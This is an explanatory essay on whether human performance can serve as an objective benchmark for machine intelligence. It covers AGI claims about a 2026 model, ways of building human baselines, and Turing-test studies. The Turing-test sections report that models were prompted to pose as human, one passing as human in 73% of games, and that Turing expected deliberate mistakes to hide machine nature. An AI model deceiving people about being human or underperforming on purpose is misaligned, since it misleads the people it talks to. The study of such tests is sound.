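# Can human performance be specified objectively enough to serve as a benchmark for machine intelligence?

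## The choices behind the phrase "human level"

"Human-level" describes a machine that performs about as well as people do, on a single task or on many. Checking such a claim requires measuring both people and the machine. The measured human result, called the human baseline, represents a larger reference population, such as all adults or all radiologists. The broadest claim of this kind is that a machine has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means that it matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. The term therefore presupposes a description of what humans can do.

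OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to Fortune (2026). Marcus also complained of "no evidence and no definitions" in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

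The complaint about definitions was fair. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) collects remarks in which Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Answering Huang on X, Brockman dated the new era loosely: "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (ASCII.jp, *「AGIは到来した」*, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*), but neither Brockman nor Huang applied that definition. Huang had made much the same announcement in March, and that time there was a test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026), which almost no human has done.

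The AGI Society, a scholarly society for AGI research, reviewed the September claims within a week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. One of these is a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The results that OpenAI reported for Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a human baseline, these percentages don't show how well a person would have done, and neither Huang nor Brockman had said which people Astra was supposed to have matched.

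### What a human standard has to settle

Measuring "human level" requires choosing which people to compare the machine with, which abilities to compare, what conditions to test them under, and which statistic to use to turn many people's results into one standard.

*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts on AI progress, sets out many of the difficulties. Several concern the reference set of abilities, the list of things a machine must do to count as matching humans. Looking like a person is usually not required. People's economically valuable skills often are, but some writers care only about a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research. Another difficulty is deciding how complete the match must be. If a few diners insist on human waiters, machines will never take over that job entirely, but AI Impacts thinks it would be silly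 to withhold the label "human-level" because of this.

The page's best example concerns how to score a machine's work. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but far cheaper. If these machines don't count as human level, AI could put all humans out of work without ever reaching human level. If they do count, someone has to decide how much worse a haircut can be. It isn't enough that buyers prefer the machine's product to the human one, because many ordinary machines already pass that test.

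Conditions include time, tools, practice and money. An AI that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level if cost is ignored, but it is too expensive to replace that person. AI Impacts uses both senses of "human-level", with and without regard to cost, because cost matters a great deal to what happens to wages but hardly matters to whether a machine could seize resources by illicit means. For the machine, conditions also include the harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. Changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

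AI Impacts' list covers cost, skills, completeness and availability, but surprisingly not which humans machines should be compared with. The definition that the page takes from large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 has the same gap. Under that definition, "high-level machine intelligence" exists once unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a category that includes both surgeons and trainees.

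Different readings of "AGI" have already spread the date of its arrival over three years, and the disagreement continues. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* sets that essay beside the views of researchers who still denied in September 2026 that any system qualified. The choice of standard would matter less if machines improved so quickly that they passed every version within a few months. AI Impacts gives this possibility some support. It noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much as a human, which suggested a short wait between "at any cost" and "at human cost", though it warned against relying on this inference.

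### Common, majority, single-person and pooled standards

The choice of statistic, which looks like the most technical of the four, can decide the verdict, yet people tend to leave it implicit. In the simplest case, where each person either can or cannot do each task, there are at least four ways to build a standard from the data.

A common standard contains only the tasks that every member of the reference population can do. A majority standard contains each task that more than half of the population can do, counted task by task. Counting who can do a task is different from taking a vote on the right answer to a question. A single-person standard contains the tasks that one actual person can do. A pooled standard contains every task that at least one person, or at least some small stated number of people, can do.

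Now let three people face three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | can | can | cannot |
| Person B | cannot | can | can |
| Person C | can | cannot | can |

At least one person fails each task, so the common standard contains no tasks and anything meets it. Each task can be done by two of the three people, so the majority standard contains all three tasks, as does the pooled standard. Yet nobody in the table can do more than two. A machine that had to meet the majority standard to count as "human-level" would have to do more of the tasks than any of the people on whom the standard is based.

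A machine that can do tasks 1 and 2 passes the common standard, as any machine would, and matches person A exactly. It does not match B or C, and it fails the majority and pooled standards. All of these verdicts follow from the same nine observations.

The gap widens with more people and tasks. If 101 people stand in a circle with one task at each position, and each person can do the task at their own position and the next fifty, then everyone can do 51 tasks, about half. Each task can also be done by exactly 51 people, a bare majority, so the majority standard includes all 101 tasks, about twice as many as any one person can do.

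The circle is one extreme. At the other, people would form a ladder, so that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The majority standard would then be what the middle person can do, and the puzzle would not arise. Actual populations lie somewhere between the two. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which brings a population closer to the ladder, but training and profession bring it closer to the circle, since few surgeons can also pilot a ship. Finding out how far the standards diverge therefore requires testing the same people on all the tasks, which a baseline that uses different volunteers for each task does not do. Graded scores have a similar problem, because a list of average scores, one per task, may not match the profile of any living person.

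Each standard is absurd in its own way. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) mocks the low ones by imagining a company that unveils a human-level AI that can neither multiply 317 by 913 nor memorise a phone number. The makers explain that most people can't do these things either. Yampolskiy also points out that one person's skills cannot be copied into another to make a "union function" of everything people can do. That union is the pooled standard. It may be a sensible goal for a machine, which could in principle hold all those skills at once, but no individual human meets it.

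AI Impacts similarly argues that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill will, in practice, be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" system is likely to look "very super-human". The term could instead mean a machine that is merely competitive with people, better at some skills and worse at others. AI Impacts finds this hard to define, since even a microscope is worth more to some companies than an employee is.

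Abilities can be pooled on the machine's side too. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It also noted that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the proof would pool the abilities of two systems and compare the total with one person.

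### "Objective" in three senses

People who call a benchmark objective may mean at least three things, and a standard can have one of them without the others.

A description of human performance may be reproducible, meaning that independent measurers who follow it get the same result. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is not reproducible, because it gives measurers no description to follow. Fridman's billion-dollar company comes closer, since two accountants could probably agree on whether it exists.

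A verdict is robust if it stays the same under other reasonable choices of people, tasks, conditions and scoring. The verdict on the machine that can do tasks 1 and 2 is not robust, even though its record is perfectly reproducible. A machine that can do all three tasks passes under every standard in the example, so robustness depends partly on how good the machine is. A pocket calculator is so much better at arithmetic than people that it doesn't matter whom we compare it with. The details of a human standard matter most when machines are near it, which is also when people argue about whether machines have reached it.

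A standard is objective in the third sense if it is value-free, meaning that someone could set it without judging what is good, important or acceptable. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) deny that definitions of AGI can be value-free. They argue that intelligence resembles health or well-being, in that anyone who uses the word assumes that some abilities are desirable. In their view, researchers who present their definition as purely technical hide this assumption. The objection applies easily to OpenAI's charter, which measures machines by economic value, a priority that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call contentious.

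Defining intelligence statistically, as whatever the scores on many mental tests have in common, still depends on human choices, because people write the tests. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that test makers include only tasks that humans can perform and validate a test by showing that it predicts things humans care about, such as success at school. That seems right, but a standard can depend on values and still be reproducible, provided that its makers say what they chose. A speed limit, for example, rests on a judgement about acceptable deaths, but a radar gun gives the same reading to any police officer who holds it.

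### Disputes over the human comparator

Yampolskiy's main argument is that "human-level" and "general" do not mean the same thing, because humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Narrow AI systems can already predict a person's age and sex from a picture of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he thinks no unaided human could learn to do either. In an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve are cut and reconnected in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives all the information, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see properly. On Yampolskiy's definition, humans therefore fall short of AGI, and a true AGI would already be a superintelligence.

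The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the definition. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, deliberately uses "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience, and admits that it is general only in that limited sense. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who established the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". An arbitrary point can still be measured and be very useful, as the freezing point of water is on the temperature scale. Yampolskiy does establish that matching people and being universal are separate goals, so evidence that a system matches people is not evidence that it is universal.

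*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) goes further and argues that "human" is ill-defined as a point of reference. Majumdar says that people differ by culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to aggregate abilities and no fixed budget of resources. These objections closely match the four choices. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything.

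He proposes treating AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the family of tasks, μ the probability with which each task comes up, Π the measure of performance and B the budget of time, memory, computing power and tools. "A is an AGI" is undefined unless the other four are specified, just as "Leeds is north" is undefined without a starting point. This also rules out Yampolskiy's universal learner. No algorithm can succeed if T contains every possible problem, because some problems are uncomputable. Someone could narrow T until success is possible, but then all the content would come from the choice of which problems to keep.

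Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict, because a system may have "cliff sets", regions of the task space where its performance drops sharply. By the paper's own definitions, however, this can happen only if the machine's average performance is already close to the threshold. If performance runs from 0 to 1, and the new mix changes the probability of any group of tasks by at most ε (this is the total variation distance), then average performance can change by at most ε. A machine that averages 0.90 against a threshold of 0.80 still passes after a shift of 0.05, because the worst it can average is 0.85.

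The bound does not cover small changes to the tasks themselves, such as rewording every question, because a system may solve one task and fail on a very similar one. Human performance can also drop sharply after a small change. Chollet's example, again taken from Yampolskiy, is the travelling salesman puzzle. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead of the shortest, people did much worse, and worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. A human baseline measured on one version would be badly wrong for the other.

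The best reply to Majumdar uses his own remedy. Every human baseline comes from particular people doing particular tasks under particular rules, and a careful report can state them all. Although the word "human" is ill-defined, a baseline such as "the median of these 200 adults, given an hour and no calculator" makes the comparison as well defined as any other measurement. Stating these details makes the comparison reproducible, but it doesn't show that those 200 adults were the right people to test.

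Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the case for ignoring most of these worries in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. The four academics, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, answered yes. They accept that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think this is harmless because people can recognise clear cases without a boundary, for example that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

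Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, and colleagues ask of machines only what people ask of each other. In an example reported by ZDNet Korea, a child, an ordinary adult and Einstein all count as generally intelligent, though their strengths differ. No individual is perfect or can do everything. Johnson, who described the comment for the authors' university, adds that they also drop any requirement that a machine work like a brain or surpass human abilities. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They argue that current language models meet the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any human meets it. Chen concludes that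 "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

This is a strong argument against pooled standards, because critics who fault a model for failing at something that some human can do are holding it to a standard that no person meets. It is weaker as a positive case, because the comment never sets a standard of its own. A true single-person standard would name somebody and require the machine to do everything that person can do. Chen and colleagues apply a looser test, in which people serve as examples of sufficient breadth, and leave readers to judge what suffices.

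The philosopher Daniel Story identified a weakness in Chen and colleagues' argument in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their argument starts from a common definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection an anthropocentric bias, but their definition was already anthropocentric. Partway through, the argument narrows the reference set of abilities to those where machines do well. Its defenders could reply that motor control was never cognitive. That would mean making the second of the four decisions again, about what belongs on the list, and the verdict depends on that decision.

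Others reject the individual as the unit of comparison. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) hold in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is mainly social and collective. If so, a machine that matches any one person has matched only part of human intelligence, and the fair comparison would be with a group working together. Such a group might do things that none of its members can do alone, so even a standard that pools their individual abilities would understate what the group can do.

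In the same *Daily Nous* discussion, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin raised the hardest objection, which is about what a human result is evidence of. Chen and colleagues say that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour and should do the same for machines. Maudlin answers that people never infer it from behaviour alone. They also know that the other person has a human brain and is not secretly reading answers off a phone. A big enough look-up table could give all the right replies with no intelligence, so background knowledge about how the answers arise is proper evidence, and ignoring it does not make the comparison fairer. Maudlin makes the same objection to Alan Turing's imitation game, the test from which Chen and colleagues start. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports a practical version of his point, that a high mark on one kind of task, such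 as an IQ test, is not enough to assume that an AI has broad abilities. That assumption is often safe for people, because testers have a century of data on which abilities go together. The same score may therefore support different conclusions about a person and a machine, even where everyone agrees on the population, the tasks, the conditions and the arithmetic.

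## Turing's imitation game, where people are both the standard and the judges

The imitation game compares a machine with a person without requiring a list of what people can do. Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd.

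In the first version of Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. On a literal reading, the human baseline is how often men manage to pass as women. Researchers now usually play a simpler game, in which a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

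Neither version needs a predefined set of abilities, because the interrogator can ask about anything that can be put in typed words. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player declines to write the sonnet and takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum with 105621, which is 100 too low. The interrogator would recognise a machine that added instantly and correctly, so Turing expected a well-programmed one to make mistakes on purpose. He also rejected the argument that human behaviour is too informal for a machine to reproduce.

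A machine therefore has to match people's weaknesses as well as their strengths. Turing admitted that this might weight the odds too heavily against the machine, noting that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic. He answered that the handicap need not trouble us if a machine passes anyway. But because of the handicap, failing the test shows very little.

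Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not set this as a pass mark. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell people from machines to some extent.

In his forecast, Turing doesn't say which population the "average" interrogator comes from, who the human player should be, or what the players know about one another. The choice of human player alone can change the standard. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes using an expert, such as a software programmer, in which case the machine would have to program well enough to pass for one.

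### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) chose ordinary people and short conversations for their version of the game. For their first experiments, in 2025, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness, whom the interrogator questions. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

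The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen gave every language model a written prompt explaining that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. For some games, they also told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

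| System | Students | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's forecast amounts to interrogators choosing the machine as the human at least 30% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both reach that threshold among Prolific workers but not among students. The threshold isn't demanding, since ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, falls less than three points short of it among Prolific workers.

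Jones and Bergen used a stricter criterion, under which a model passes if the rate at which judges choose it as the human is not significantly below 50%. As they point out, a model can then pass because the experiment failed to find a difference. This makes it easier to pass in a small experiment than in a large one. Prolific workers chose GPT-4.5 without a persona in 42% of 76 games, which was not significantly below half, but the same rate over 300 games would have been. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona doesn't have this weakness, because both groups of judges chose it significantly more often than the real person.

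The persona made a great difference, which might look like a trick. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. They are right, but they did not treat the two sides equally. They had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combination that worked best, whereas nobody selected or coached the human witnesses. They concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

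### What it means to seem more human than a human

According to ZDNet Korea, Chen and colleagues cite the 73% as part of their evidence that AI already has general intelligence. The figure is the share of choices between two witnesses in which judges took GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human. They chose the actual person in the other 27%, so the 73% is not a test score that beat a separate human score.

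Interrogators would pick a perfect copy of a typical witness as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means that they were responding to some difference between the machine and the people, but interpreting it the wrong way round. Anyone who knew this could have reversed every choice and been right 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from the people it played against.

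Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen add that if two real people competed, one of them would probably seem more human too, so a machine can be better than most people at seeming human, just as it can be better at writing poetry. This seems a fair account of the 73%, but the skill is peculiar because most people have never had to practise convincing a stranger that they are human.

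The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing had let the interrogator choose which abilities to test, and these interrogators chose mostly social ones. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

### Longer conversations and other judges

Five minutes may be too short for a careful interrogator, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which 205 Prolific workers played fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona as before, GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Prolific workers had chosen LLaMa in 65% of five-minute games, but chance could explain a drop of that size.

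Other experiments have given quite different figures. In two earlier three-party tests that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time. An easier version leaves out the rival human, and the interrogator decides whether a single partner is a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used this version and found that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

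Jones and Bergen left hour-long conversations and expert judges to future work. In their data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people better interrogators. This is weak evidence about experts, because being familiar with chatbots is different from being trained to detect them.

Software can do much better than these interrogators. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave machine judges 557 pairs of the five-minute conversations. Human judges had classified 55% of the pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of the text. When the machine had a persona, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the humans' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's held steady. But GPTZero did poorly on ELIZA, which Claude recognised every time. Hager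 and colleagues note that some of the machine judges' advantage may come from having been trained on the older models' writing.

A judge may fail to identify a machine because its text contains no clues or because the judge misses the clues it contains. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two reasons in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed 3,824 people pairs of short written answers to questions about stories involving, for example, irony and deception. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical model, using features such as typing errors and punctuation, separated the human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did contain clues, which people mostly missed.

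The wording of the question changed how well people could tell AI answers from human ones. Zhao and colleagues showed judges pairs containing one answer of each kind, so asking which came from the AI was equivalent to asking which came from the human. Yet people scored 0.77 on the first question and 0.27 on the second, on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored about 2 on both. The judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, so these results may not apply to live conversation.

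A verdict by human judges is about as reproducible as an opinion poll. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, published the transcripts and repeated the test on new people. The systems ranked in nearly the same order with students as with Prolific workers, but the share of games in which judges picked each system as the human differed by 6 to 21 percentage points. No one can repeat the 73% result exactly now that OpenAI has withdrawn the model, and people's expectations of AI will change too. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think with a Gallup poll. His game also relies on people's opinions, but it asks them a question that has a right answer.

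The verdict is more reproducible than robust, because it depends on the judge and on whether the model is given a persona. GPT-4.5 with a persona passes with two groups of lay interrogators but fails when GPTZero is the judge, and without the persona it fails with students. Turing's rules call for a human interrogator, so GPTZero's verdicts arguably don't count. If they don't, "indistinguishable" only means that untrained people can't tell the difference through a chat window alone.

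### French's seagulls

Even if every judge agreed, the imitation game might measure the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and two well-known objections challenge the game's construct validity from opposite directions.

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objects that intelligent machines would fail. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its two philosophers can't define flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. The test is for flying like a seagull, perhaps like a seagull from that island. French argues that the imitation game similarly tests for the intelligence of people from a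 particular culture.

The argument depends on what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects on a sample of people the day before the test, give both players the same task, and pick as the human the player whose times are closer to the sample's average. Other questions look more ordinary, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French thought that a machine could answer as people do only if it had a body and had lived as people do, with experiences such as falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries.

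One reply is that such questions are unfair because they have little to do with intelligence. French answered that no one can separate them from fair ones, since questions about poetry, jokes or advertising rely on the same associations. He therefore thought that any attempt to repair the test so that it measured intelligence in general would fail.

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) disputed the claim about bodies, arguing that a computer could learn the associations from the statistics of text. To show this, Turney wrote a simple program that counted how often words occurred together on web pages, but it did poorly on questions that depend on how two things are related. Language models learn far more from text than this program did. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because the models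 had trained on so many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind.

This counts against French's prediction, though Jones and Bergen's interrogators had not prepared questions in the way he describes. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) came closer to his method by including word association. They compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks and found the gap narrowing.

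French's method also brings back a problem that Turing avoided, which is having to describe human performance. The interrogator now needs a human baseline, the average of a sample, and assumes that the human player will be closer to it than the machine. But suppose people rate dry leaves 4 on average, with individual ratings commonly two points higher or lower. A machine that has learned the averages can answer 4 and be closer than most people are. Over a hundred questions, it would beat almost any human player, much as GPT-4.5 did. An interrogator could catch it by looking for answers that are suspiciously close to the average, but would then also need to know how much people vary.

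French was probably wrong about how hard the test would be for a machine without a body, but his view of what it measures has held up well. He assumed that the interrogator and both players share a culture, and the students at San Diego also shared a campus. They could ask about the latest slang or where to eat lunch, which may be why they did better than the Prolific workers. Most of them still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over a fellow student.

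### Block's table of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block raised the opposite worry in 1981, that a machine with no intelligence could pass. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, describe his imaginary machine as a gigantic table that stores the first few minutes of every likely conversation. At each turn, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. To an interrogator, it would behave just like a system that understood language. Maudlin used this kind of look-up table to argue against Chen and colleagues.

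Turing had considered a cruder version, a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought follow-up questions would expose it, as they expose a student who has learned a subject by rote. Follow-up questions would not expose Block's table, because it has an entry for each of them.

An obvious objection to Block's example is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, about eleven of them from the interrogator, and a table for eleven turns needs 1,000¹¹ = 10³³ entries. Each further turn multiplies the number by 1,000. So when an actual machine gets through a long, unscripted conversation, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table, and more confident the longer the conversation lasts. The objection doesn't refute Block's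 point of principle, because our confidence depends on knowing what can be built as well as on watching the machine talk.

Bigelow and Ullman tested whether ordinary people share Block's intuition. They taught a simple programming language to a total of 598 online volunteers and showed them pairs of programs that steered an agent through a maze. The volunteers saw each pair run on a single maze and picked the better program. When both programs made the same moves, people tended to prefer the one that would solve more of the other possible mazes. They also preferred shorter programs to longer ones that did equally well.

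The preference for shorter programs supports Block, since it concerns how a program works and not what it does. The preference for programs that solve more mazes is more ambiguous because it still concerns behaviour, though in mazes that nobody had run. Turing could have accommodated it by letting the interrogator ask more questions.

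## Whether human behaviour can be described objectively

Most benchmarks require their makers to describe human behaviour in advance, by recording what people did and deciding which responses count as correct. The imitation game needs no such description, because the interrogator judges each reply as it comes. Philosophers have given two reasons to doubt that benchmark makers can record and score behaviour objectively. One is that skilled behaviour doesn't follow rules, so nobody could write it all down. The other, which is the harder problem for benchmarks, is that a record of movements doesn't show what a person was doing until somebody interprets it.

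### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

In 1950, Turing considered "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour" and agreed that no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every situation, even at traffic lights. A driver might have a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping may seem safest, yet that decision could cause another difficulty later.

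In Turing's reconstruction of his opponents' argument, a person with a definite set of rules for living would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people can't be machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something without such rules may still be a machine, just as something that isn't a dog may still be an animal.

Turing suspected that the argument persuades people because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument would be valid if it were about laws of behaviour, since Turing accepted that every machine obeys such laws. But anyone making it would then have to show that no complete set of laws governs human behaviour. Only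 scientific observation could find such laws, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which observers could say they had searched enough to rule them out.

Turing used a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer to show how little observation can reveal. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. It followed fixed rules throughout, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict its response to an untried number. Trying every number at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years.

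A benchmark also consists of a limited number of observations, but it doesn't have to predict individual replies. Suppose we gave Turing's program 400 sixteen-figure numbers chosen at random and counted how many of its replies were even. The standard error of a proportion p in n random trials is √(p(1−p)/n), which is at most 0.025 when n is 400. The share of even replies in our sample would therefore very probably be within five percentage points of the share for all sixteen-figure numbers, even though we still couldn't predict any single reply.

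A human baseline can work in the same way. If testers draw tasks at random from a stated collection and people solve 80% of them, the testers can estimate people's success rate on the whole collection without knowing how they solved the tasks. The estimate doesn't apply to tasks outside the collection. Testers must also be able to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, which is often harder for human behaviour than for odd and even numbers.

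### Dreyfus on skill without rules

People might unconsciously follow rules they can't state. Many AI researchers of the 1960s assumed something like this and tried to write the rules into programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that they had confused a formula that describes behaviour with a process that produces it. Differential equations describe a planet's orbit, for example, but the planet doesn't solve them in order to move.

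Riding a bicycle is the usual human example. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers that way, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi calculated that the radius of the resulting curve should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who thinks that no human can ride by using the formula but that a robot with faster reactions might. Knowing the mechanics isn't enough for people. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes how a man named Destin expected to ride an altered bicycle by understanding how it worked and consciously adjusting his movements, but failed completely.

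Dreyfus also drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a rule doesn't settle when it applies. Drivers who stop at red lights have to know that they may go if a police officer waves them through. They would then need a rule for recognising police officers, with exceptions for actors and people in fancy dress. If applying each rule took another rule, nobody could start, so at some point people must simply see what a situation requires. This shows that people don't consult a rule at every step, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that could do what they do, because a computer's hardware also carries out its most basic instructions without further instructions.

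Dreyfus's evidence from experts is more direct. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes how learners begin with rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and drop them as they improve. The brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though he must have had little attention left for working through moves.

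Chess also damaged Dreyfus's reputation. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that he became notorious for wrongly predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Dreyfus believed that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, whereas the programs of the time searched a tree of moves and countermoves that soon grew too large. According to Collins, everyone was surprised that programs could win by searching only a little further and estimating the strength of positions. Their victory did not settle whether Dreyfus had described grandmasters correctly, because a machine can beat people at a task without doing it the way they do.

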